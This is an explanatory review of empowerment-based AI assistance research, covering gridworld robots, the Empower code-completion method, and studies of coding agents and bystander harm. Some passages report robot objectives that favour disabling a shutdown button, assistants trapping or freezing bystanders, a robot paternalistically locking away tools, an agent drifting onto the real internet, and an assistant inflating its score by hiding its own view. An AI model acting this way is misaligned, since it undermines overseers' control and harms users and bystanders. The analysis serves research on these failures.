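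Heitzig and Potham suggest removing the designer's discretion by treating every possible continuation of events as a goal. This also makes the score easier to compute, because the assistant no longer has to add up the goals one by one. Unfortunately, it brings the switches back into the score. Over three steps without discounting, the person with seven switches can bring about 585 continuations, counting shorter ones and the present moment, while the person with four doors can bring about 28. The switches therefore score 9.2 bits and the doors 4.8. Unless somebody judges that people don't care about the switches and leaves them off the list of goals, the score rewards the assistant for controlling them.

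### Orders, menus and confirmation

An assistant with no beliefs about a person's goal can still do what she tells it. In the 2025 model, the person expects the worst from any action the assistant hasn't ruled out. The assistant can therefore increase her power by promising in advance to obey certain commands. For instance, it can label one button "kitchen" and another "office", and commit to going wherever she chooses without having to guess which she will press. If there are fewer buttons than goals, it can group similar goals and assign a button to each group.

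Too many buttons would confuse her, and Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant limits the number while one that maximises empowerment doesn't. For a Boltzmann-rational person and one goal per button, the best number is

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The limit still allows many buttons, though. With β = 5 and an exponent of 2, the assistant would offer about 147 buttons, and she would press the right one only half the time. With ten buttons, she would be right 94% of the time. An exponent of 4 would reduce the number of buttons to 49 and raise her accuracy to 76%, but it would also make the assistant more willing to sacrifice some of her goals for others.

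The assistant also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer takes one step, and γ is 0.99. If the assistant acts on her first answer, her capability for either of two goals is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.96, because the assistant starts again whenever her answers disagree. Asking her to confirm twice lowers it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the benefit of preventing more mistakes. The assistant asks in case she answered by mistake, whereas REVOIR, the method for clarifying questions described earlier, asks because it is unsure what she wants.

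The same objective gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables a button that would destroy it unless she is very unlikely to use the button. The robot leaves a pause button working only if she would press it less than about one time in eleven.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested the approach in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn from the score, but not that the score is better than empowerment, which should also favour opening a door to new squares. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

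### Combining the approaches

Du and colleagues suggested combining goal inference with empowerment. Their results from the centre of the grid show that an assistant can act on less certain guesses if it can recover from wrong ones. Inference from a short, correct list of goals got the person to her goal in 2.57 steps, against 4.8 with empowerment. If a wrong guess leaves her stuck for the full 1,000 steps, the assistant should act on its guess only when it is at least 99.8% sure. If it can detect the mistake after ten wasted steps and switch to empowerment, 82% is enough.

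Heitzig and Potham propose a gradual version, in which the assistant replaces the equal weights on goals with probabilities that change as it watches her. A designer could choose any point between their approach and an assistance game by adjusting how fast the assistant learns and forgets. The exponent still affects what the assistant chooses. Suppose the robot can either clear the kitchen doorway completely or partly clear both doorways, which gives her an 80% chance of getting through either. If it is 70% sure she wants the kitchen, partly clearing both gives her an 80% chance of success, and clearing only the kitchen doorway gives her 70%. But with an exponent of 2, partly clearing both scores 0.64 and clearing the kitchen doorway scores 0.70, so the robot clears the kitchen doorway. Heitzig and Potham also suggest letting an assistant infer and pursue one person's goal as long as its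 actions don't reduce people's combined power in the long run.

A working system that adapts its help to its uncertainty comes from Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*. Their helper assists with household tasks such as setting a table or stocking a fridge in simulated apartments. A neural network proposes several goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. When she does something that a prediction doesn't include, the helper discards that guess, and when none are left it proposes new ones. It then looks for a smaller task that many of the remaining guesses share, and weighs

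(probability that the task is needed) × (steps it would save her)

against the helper's own effort and the disturbance to the home. If she has picked up two forks, for instance, she probably needs two plates, but they could belong on either of two tables. Suppose putting the plates on the right table would save her ten steps, and handing them to her would save seven. With the tables equally likely, the first option saves five steps on average, so the helper hands her the plates.

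In Puig and colleagues' tests, NOPA outperformed every method it was compared with, whether a program or a human player did the chores. A helper that maximised empowerment sped up the tasks only a little. NOPA doesn't measure empowerment, so it isn't quite the combination Du and colleagues had in mind. When it is unsure of the goal, it gives help that suits several of its guesses, so it still depends on those guesses being reasonable.

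Two systems apply similar ideas to shared control, where a person and a program steer the same robot. BRACE, the method in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), uses the probabilities it assigns to all the possible goals to decide how much to assist, and its advantage was clearest when the goal was very uncertain. The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) maintains several possible forms of assistance and refines them as the person acts, instead of committing to one guess.

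An assistant can also learn from what the person says. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes one that updates its belief over goals from her words and actions together. It must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of her goal. If it has stood still so far and assumes that this was part of her plan, it will conclude that she has a goal she doesn't need help with, and keep standing still.

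## Does the approach work for language-model assistants?

Programming assistants often write a long block of code that is right except for one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues' method, Empower, trains a language model to write only the part it can predict and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real choice herself. Unlike ESR, Empower needs only a collection of finished programs to train on.

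### Writing the predictable part

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. To make a training example, Empower cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model reads the code before the cut and calculates how probable the tokens after it were. Empower then keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

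The designer chooses η, and a value of 0.32 means that the continuation must have a probability above 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.4.

| Token | Its own probability | Probability of the continuation so far | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.47 |

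The fourth token takes the total far below 0.80, so this example trains the assistant to stop after three tokens. The fourth token might be, for instance, the name of the next function to call, when several functions would make sense.

The limit applies to the probability of the whole continuation, so small uncertainties about each token accumulate. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the continuation's probability falls below 0.80 at the 23rd token, and the assistant learns to stop there even if no decision is near.

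### How much of empowerment is left?

Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment, which counts only the influence a person actually uses. They shorten the horizon to a single step by setting γ to 0, and replace the mutual information with an upper limit:

I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text) ≤ H(next token)

They then estimate this entropy from one sample, as −log₂ of the language model's probability for what the person wrote. Suppose the person begins a loop with "for" 90% of the time and with "while" otherwise. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the program contains "for" and 3.32 bits if it contains "while". The estimates are right on average, but each training example uses only one of them.

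The upper limit is exact if nobody deletes anything, because the future text then still contains the token she typed and H(next token | future text) is zero. But in that case every token has complete influence over the future simply by staying on the page, so the limit measures only how hard the token was to predict. This is why random variable names would score well.

Empower also doesn't maximise anything during training. ESR learns which of its actions lead to situations where the person has more influence. Empower picks out text that would give her little influence if she wrote it, and has the assistant write that text for her, without ever comparing the situations that result. In the hallway example, ESR might learn to open a door, while Empower would carry her along the stretch with no doors. This can still increase her control in the original sense, because someone with an hour to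 write a program could finish a wider range of programs if she didn't have to type the routine parts.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A larger language model played the programmer and saw the problem, while the assistant saw only the code so far. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested text, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens.

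The results below are percentages of problems solved, with standard errors of one to two points. One baseline learned to write the next 20 tokens of a program, whatever they were. The other was the untrained model, limited to 10 tokens per suggestion.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
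| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every row, although its lead over the untrained Qwen3 8B was too small to distinguish from chance with Llama as the programmer. The original abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, which these results don't support. Compared with the 20-token baseline, the improvement averages 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The largest single improvement is 191%, so Ellis and colleagues may have mistaken it for the average. They leave the 192% figure out of a later conference abstract.

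Acceptance turned out to be a poor measure of help. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of the short suggestions from the untrained Llama assistant and only 32% of Empower's, yet solved far more problems with Empower. Ellis and colleagues therefore also scored each correct program by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and gave incorrect programs zero. If the programmer reads 400 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 of her own, a correct program scores 0.87. Empower had the highest average on this measure too.

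The simulation favoured a cautious assistant because the simulated programmer couldn't change earlier code, so any mistake it accepted was permanent. The simulation also made prediction easier, because the assistant was trained on programs generated by the same model that played the programmer. None of the baselines was a programmer working alone, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the weaker assistants helped a little or did harm.

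### Eighteen real programmers

The user study addresses some of these worries. Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems. One problem was to simulate a player walking around a grid with lava in it. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama 8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

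| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as more enjoyable to use | 78% | 22% |
| Chosen as more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would have enjoyed using Empower more (p = 0.015). The differences in acceptance and deletion were also significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). The reported results don't show whether participants finished faster or more often.

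Some of these advantages are smaller than they appear. People rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants, and because Empower made fewer suggestions, they accepted about 17 each from it, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from the untrained model.

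The study also used a lower threshold than the simulation, which had required a probability of about 80%. Participants in a pilot tended to prefer η = 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above 1/16, or 6.25%. With η = 4, the assistant in the earlier example would write the fourth token and continue. It could write through three separate 40% choices if everything between them were certain, since 0.4³ is 6.4%. The low threshold is less reckless than it sounds, because a dozen tokens at 80% each also have a combined probability of only about 7%. But the assistant that participants tended to prefer did not reliably stop at decisions.

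Participants may just have liked shorter and rarer suggestions. Testing a third assistant, with suggestions as short and rare as Empower's but arbitrary stopping points, would have shown whether Empower's way of choosing where to stop also mattered. The study is decent evidence that making suggestions shorter and rarer makes an autocomplete tool more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that Empower's stopping method is responsible.

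### Does predicting text mean inferring intentions?

Ellis and colleagues say that their kind of assistance doesn't try to infer the person's goal. Empower receives no list of goals, reward function or user ratings. The model that calculates the probabilities isn't given the problem the programmer is solving. When her possible goals call for different text, no continuation is very probable, so the assistant stops.

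However, a prediction of what somebody will write next depends on what she is probably trying to do:

P(next text | text so far) = Σ P(next text | goal, text so far) × P(goal | text so far)

The sum runs over her possible goals, and the last factor is what a goal-inferring assistant calculates. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to want a list in ascending or descending order, and the next token has a probability of 98% if she wants descending order and 2% if she doesn't. Its overall probability is 50%, so an assistant with a limit of 80% stops. If she has named her function "sort_descending", making descending order 99% likely, the token's probability rises to 97% and the assistant writes it. A language model needn't represent goals separately to make this prediction, but it has to use the same evidence in much the same way. Ellis and colleagues instructed their assistants to "try to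 infer what the human wants".

Some text is predictable under every goal, such as the lines that read a program's input, and Empower needs no inference for it. For other text, Empower arguably infers goals implicitly but avoids acting on doubtful guesses. An assistant that kept an explicit belief over goals could also avoid acting on doubtful guesses.

Predicting text does avoid one of the problems with inferring rewards. Empower predicts both what a person wants and the mistakes she makes, so it doesn't need to separate them. But it can repeat her mistakes. If she always starts counting from the wrong number, a good predictor will too. The threshold also doesn't depend on the stakes, so Empower needs no more certainty to complete a command that deletes a file than to finish a comment.

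An assistant that relies on confident predictions can also leave most of the work to the user. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the autocomplete-style assistant saved builders far less work than AssistanceZero, which acted on uncertain beliefs about the plan. The gap could be smaller in programming, since programs may have more routine parts than houses do. But Ellis and colleagues compared Empower only with other text predictors, so their results don't show whether it would beat an assistant that infers the programmer's goal and acts on it.

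### Measuring influence and agency

Other researchers have used empowerment to evaluate language models, but so far they have mostly measured the model's own empowerment. Song and colleagues estimated how much influence agents had over websites in WebArena, a benchmark of realistic browsing tasks. In three of its four areas, agents with more influence also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship in the fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

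Two of their failures resemble the board of useless switches. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model scored well because 40% of its attempts ended up on the real internet, where it could reach many pages unrelated to its task. In a simulated shop's customer service, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the measure counted the wide variety of resulting error messages as influence. Anyone using the same measure to decide how to help a person would have to rule out such cases.

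The measure may be more useful as a warning. Song and colleagues tested an agent in an online shop's control panel, with the login details hidden on another page. The agent's estimated influence averaged 0.27 bits when it typed a valid username or password, and −0.09 bits when it typed an invalid one. The true value can't be negative, so the −0.09 reflects estimation error. A monitor could use the measure to detect that an agent had just gained access to something, without needing a list of everything worth guarding.

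*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures assistants' support for the user by their behaviour rather than in bits. It tests six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and helping people learn without handing them the answer. Each of 25 models received 500 simulated messages per behaviour, and another language model marked the replies. The marking model's scores agreed fairly well with the average ratings of 468 people, and more closely than individual people agreed with one another.

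The models averaged 24% for asking clarifying questions, but the four newest in the main comparison scored between 62% and 81%. The average for leaving important decisions to the user was 39%. A typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unconventional values, such as a strong preference for palindromes over money.

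These scores depend on judgements about what supports people. An experienced user may prefer that the assistant make sensible assumptions and answer immediately rather than ask a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimise for the scores. Each test also covers only a single exchange, while people can give up control gradually over many exchanges.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a person disempowered when her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt the words weren't theirs.

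Such a person can still type anything she likes, so her potential empowerment may not have fallen. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. This matters for Empower because its main result with real people is that they preferred it, and people can also like an assistant that takes control away from them.

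### Agents that work for a day

Coding agents now finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and each turn produced about 2,400 words of output. Even if every word were 99% predictable, an assistant with Empower's limit of 0.80 would stop more than 100 times while writing that much text.

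An agent therefore needs a way to tell which decisions belong to the person. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it, according to a language model's reading of the transcripts. The long horizon that Ellis and colleagues gave up would distinguish the two kinds of decision, because a day's work may depend on the choice of database. A one-step horizon doesn't distinguish them, since choosing a database and choosing a variable name each take one step, and neither does unpredictability.

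An agent doesn't need to ask about everything it is unsure of. The rules that developers write for their agents in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) include one against asking the user anything the agent could find out with its own tools. For example, an agent can check which version of a library is installed, but it can't look up whether the user would prefer a quick fix or a thorough one.

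*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The first preference concerns the stakes, which Empower's threshold doesn't take into account. The second is closer to what Empower is meant to detect. A single threshold is unlikely to suit everybody, because the freedom developers gave their agents varied far more between developers than between kinds of work.

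Stopping for approval also gives people control only if they review the requests. In the same survey, 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and those who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve actions this way. If a programmer approves 99 requests in 100 whatever they contain, each answer carries at most 0.08 bits of information. Her effective empowerment is then close to zero, even though she can still refuse.

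One response is to learn from each person when to ask. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that records which actions a developer approves, rejects or corrects, and uses the record to decide whether to check in before similar actions. It considers 13 features, such as a change's size and security sensitivity. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, Hedwig asked before all four changes that a language model had judged to need approval, and before two others. Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written rules, asked before two of the four. With an invented permissive developer, Hedwig asked unnecessarily four times, and Claude Code never did.

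Hedwig still relies on inference, but it estimates how much oversight a person wants instead of what she wants built. It also still has to distinguish preferences from mistakes. A developer who approves requests without reading them looks much like one who trusts the agent, and if Hedwig interprets her approvals as trust, it will ask her less often.

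## Whom can an assistant harm by maximising one person's control?

An assistant that maximises a person's control can harm that person, because much of what people want involves giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of having a child. Signing a lease, promising to be somewhere on Friday and handing in an essay also involve giving up options. A woman with four job offers can still end up in any of four jobs, which is 2 bits of control. Once she signs a contract, she has one job and 0 bits, so an assistant that counts only these options scores higher by stopping her from signing.

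A commitment can also open options later, and an assistant that looks far enough ahead will count those too. Say a woman has 3 bits of control each term while her evenings are free. A medical course would cut that to 1 bit for eight terms, and being a doctor would then give her 5 bits for good. The course costs her 2 bits a term at first and gains her 2 bits a term afterwards. An assistant that adds up her discounted empowerment therefore favours the course if

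γ⁸ > 1/2

which means a discount factor above about 0.917 per term. With a factor of 0.95 it would help her apply, and with 0.9 it would discourage her. Whether she wants to be a doctor doesn't come into it.

Salge and Polani admit that a robot would need a much longer time horizon to allow for things that people dislike at first but benefit from later. They compare this with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent long-term damage. They think their method suits short encounters best, where the robot mainly has to avoid getting in somebody's way.

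Finishing a task also removes options, since a letter can't be changed once it's posted. The Lunar Lander copilot kept hovering instead of landing for the same reason. Someone who just wants the letter sent doesn't need those options, and she may not want to make the decisions either. Ellis and colleagues intend their programming assistant to leave the important choices to its user. A shopkeeper who needs a web page by lunchtime, and has no opinion about how it stores its data, would get half a program and a decision she can't make.

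An assistant that protects a person's future options may also refuse her things now. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can give someone the means to hurt herself. If its objective includes her future power, it weighs the power she gains from having the means against what she would lose through an injury. As an invented example, suppose her power is 0.01 bits higher on any day she has a saw, an injury would lower it by 4 bits for the rest of her life, and the discount factor γ is 0.999 per day. The injury then counts for about 4 / (1 − 0.999) = 4,000 bits, so the robot keeps the saw locked away if the risk is above 1 in 400,000 a day, or roughly 1 in 1,100 a year. A keen woodworker might happily accept that risk, but the calculation leaves out her enjoyment of woodwork.

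### The case for clearing the path

Acting on a guess can also take away options. While a robot is carrying someone to the wrong room, she can't walk the other way, as she could if it had only cleared the hallway. The robot could ask her where she is going, but Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people and can make help feel like a burden.

Some evidence suggests that people value control for its own sake. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people's mental health suffers when their actions seem to have random results or none. They also cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which participants associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. If that holds more widely, a robot that carries people everywhere could leave them worse off even if it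 always takes them to the right room.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. But parents also insist on school and bedtime because they have a view about what is good for the child, and an empowerment-maximising assistant is supposed to work without such a view.

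Maximising a measure of control doesn't guarantee that people feel in control. In the Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues asked players whether the copilot often overrode useful commands. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was strong agreement, the copilot with the empowerment bonus scored 4.5 and the one without it 5.35. The difference favours the bonus, but it was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The 4.5 is also above the midpoint, so players on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that the copilot meant to increase their control often overrode useful commands. They still tended to prefer that copilot. Their average preference for it was 4.9, and the most common answer was 7.

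Du and colleagues add that the right balance between autonomy and help probably varies between people and cultures. A wheelchair user may want a robot to fetch her cup one day and to move a chair out of her way another day. Measuring her empowerment doesn't show which she wants, because fetching a cup she could have reached herself doesn't increase it.

### When somebody else is in the building

An assistant that maximises one person's control can harm bystanders, people who share the environment but aren't being assisted. Suppose a robot moves boxes out of a hallway for someone heading to the kitchen. If it stacks them against an office door, she loses nothing she cares about, but a colleague inside the office loses a great deal.

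Most workplaces have bystanders. A hospital robot may assist a nurse, but it also moves among patients and other staff. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, has said people won't regularly use a device for an adult patient unless it also makes the caregiver's life a lot easier.

One person's control can directly reduce another's. Salge and Polani observe that control over a shared part of the environment is a limited resource, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. In many stairwells, switches at the top and bottom control the same lamp, and flipping either one turns it on or off. If the person upstairs tosses a coin to decide whether to flip her switch, the person downstairs has no influence over whether the lamp ends up on.

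| What the person upstairs does | Control of the person downstairs |
|---|---|
| Flips her switch half the time | 0 bits |
| Flips it one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Nothing, because a robot has taped over her switch | 1 bit |

A robot that maximises the control of the person downstairs has a reason to fetch the tape, because its objective treats the person upstairs as a source of noise. This is true even though nobody designed the robot to be hostile to her.

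### Four grids with a bottleneck

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested whether assistants learn to do this. In their simulations, a user and a bystander move around a small grid with walls and movable blocks. Each earns a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after touching a key. They can't walk through each other, but both can stand on the star at once, so neither gains from the other's failure. The researchers first trained the user and bystander by reinforcement learning, with an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed both people's behaviour and trained the assistant to maximise the user's control, without telling it either person's goal.

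They tried four scores for control. One is the mutual information between the user's actions and her later states, estimated by simulating random actions. The others are the variance that Du and colleagues used for Lunar Lander, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' two measures of choice, the number of reachable states and their entropy. (The paper describes the first score as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it is really a lower bound on potential empowerment, because someone with regular habits can have less effective empowerment than random steps would give her.)

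All four scores led the assistant to reduce the bystander's control, in all four of the grids that Yang and colleagues designed by hand.

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull blocks beside it | It pushed a block into a hallway, which freed the user and shut the bystander in |
| Walk around and push blocks, but not pull them | It helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much |
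| Move any block, without having a body on the grid | It still reduced the bystander's control |
| Move any block, or freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the grid with pushing and pulling, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the block alone. It could also have pulled the block back afterwards, but it never did. The invented numbers below show why.

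| Assistant's choice | User's control | Bystander's control | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 1 bit | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Step aside | 3 bits | 4 bits | 7 bits |
| Push the block into the hallway | 3 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |

An assistant that looks only at the user's column has no reason to prefer stepping aside to blocking the hallway. If blocking it gave the user even 0.01 bits more control, the assistant would block it.

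The grid where the assistant can only push matters for safety because restricting what a system can do is a common way to limit the damage it causes. Here the restriction made the assistant less helpful but left the harm almost unchanged. It also made some of the harm permanent, since the assistant couldn't undo a push by pulling.

### When the theory predicts harm

Yang and colleagues' theorem depends on what they call local trade-off actions, each of which lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least a fixed amount, δ. An assistant that considers only the user's empowerment will take such an action if it raises that empowerment more than any alternative would. Ten of these actions with a δ of 0.2 bits lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 bits, unless something else restores some of it. This can happen even when the two people don't want conflicting things, as long as the assistant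 can change something in their surroundings that affects them both, such as a narrow hallway.

The researchers tested how much the people's goals mattered by moving the key and the star in the first grid while keeping its walls, blocks and starting positions, which gave 110 variations. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five. This happened in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the block.

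This is good evidence that the harm doesn't depend on a conflict of goals, but it doesn't show that the harm is common. The assistant's score includes neither the key nor the star, so the assistant was solving almost the same problem 110 times. The researchers had also built the grid with a bottleneck and trapped the user in a corner, and they acknowledge that disempowerment doesn't occur in every layout. The simulated bystander had learned to get around while the assistant acted at random, and her behaviour was fixed before it learned to shut hallways, so she couldn't adapt or object as a real colleague would.

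An assistant's treatment of other people also depends on what it expects them to do. Salge and Polani describe a computer game by Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a companion character accompanies the player. The companion's model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion avoided the player's line of fire and tended to keep away. It was less inclined to flee when the model also assumed that the player wouldn't kill it.

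An assistant that knows the user's goal can still disempower a bystander, although Yang and colleagues present disempowerment as a problem with objectives that ignore people's goals. If the assistant pursued only the user's goal and gave no weight to anyone else's, it would have a reason to block or freeze the bystander whenever that got the user to the star sooner.

### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the sum. With the invented numbers in the table above, this makes stepping aside the best choice, and the user loses nothing.

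Yang and colleagues wrongly expected that this would not be enough. They trained an assistant on the sum in the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander's empowerment rose, ending on average 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. In the rest, it ended 0.59% below that level, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. (The paper's main text gives the share that rose as 52%, but its appendix gives 51 of 106, or 48%, so one of them probably has the two groups swapped.) The appendix still classes the second group as disempowered. This yes-or-no measure treats trivial and serious losses alike, so the earlier count of 106 out of 110 shows how often bystanders lost some control, but not how much.

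With the remedy, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that considered only her, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original grid, both still did better than with a random assistant. Breaking ties in the bystander's favour would not reduce the user's reward, so the loss suggests that their interests conflicted in many of the variations, or that the assistant spent time on the bystander that the user needed.

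The sum that Yang and colleagues tested gives the user and the bystander equal weight. A designer could look for a better compromise by giving the bystander a smaller weight. Any weight above zero makes the assistant step aside when the alternatives are equally good for the user, and a small one would seldom reduce her control by much.

Equal weights become less practical as the number of bystanders grows. On a ward with one nurse and 20 patients, the nurse's control would be one term out of 21, and the robot might rarely assist her. It would also have to know what each patient is able to do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic. A plain sum also doesn't protect individuals, because it increases if a patient loses their last bit of control and the nurse gains more than one bit. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula for sharing power to discourage this kind of exchange.

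### Choosing whose control counts

Someone has to decide whose control the assistant maximises. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents ESR, a method that assumes a single person. According to the paper, this is equivalent to maximising the empowerment of everyone other than the assistant, treated as one agent, and the method is easy to restrict to one chosen individual. Treating everyone as one agent ignores how control is divided within the group. Two people have 2 bits of control between them whether each controls one lamp or one of them controls both. The paper warns designers to take care over whom they empower, given how unequally power has been distributed in the past.

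A robot that maximises one person's control can also harm itself. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot should also maintain its own empowerment, as a substitute for Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence. In the computer game, a companion maximised a weighted combination of its own control and the player's. When enemies threatened both of them, it first moved out of danger and then rescued the player, who took minor damage in the meantime. Salge and Polani reasonably defend this behaviour because the player could withstand the damage and might be better off with a companion that was still alive. But their defence depends on the companion correctly forecasting the damage.

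ESR's developers point out that changing one sign turns it into a method for minimising a person's control, which someone could use to handicap political opponents. The assistant wouldn't need to know the victim's plans, only to observe her actions and their consequences. A robot could use the same information to lock a door she needs as to open it for her. An assistant can also cause harm without the sign change when two people share something that only one of them can control, as when maximising a landlord's control over the heating minimises the tenant's.

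ESR's developers warn about assistants that can restrict their own observations. Such an assistant can raise its score without changing anything for the person. The woman carrying an empty kettle had an effective empowerment of zero, because anyone could see where she was going. If the robot turns its camera so that the kettle is out of view, and the kitchen and the office then look equally likely, her next step gives 1 bit of information about where she will end up. The robot's score rises from 0 to 1 bit, even if the kitchen door is still locked.
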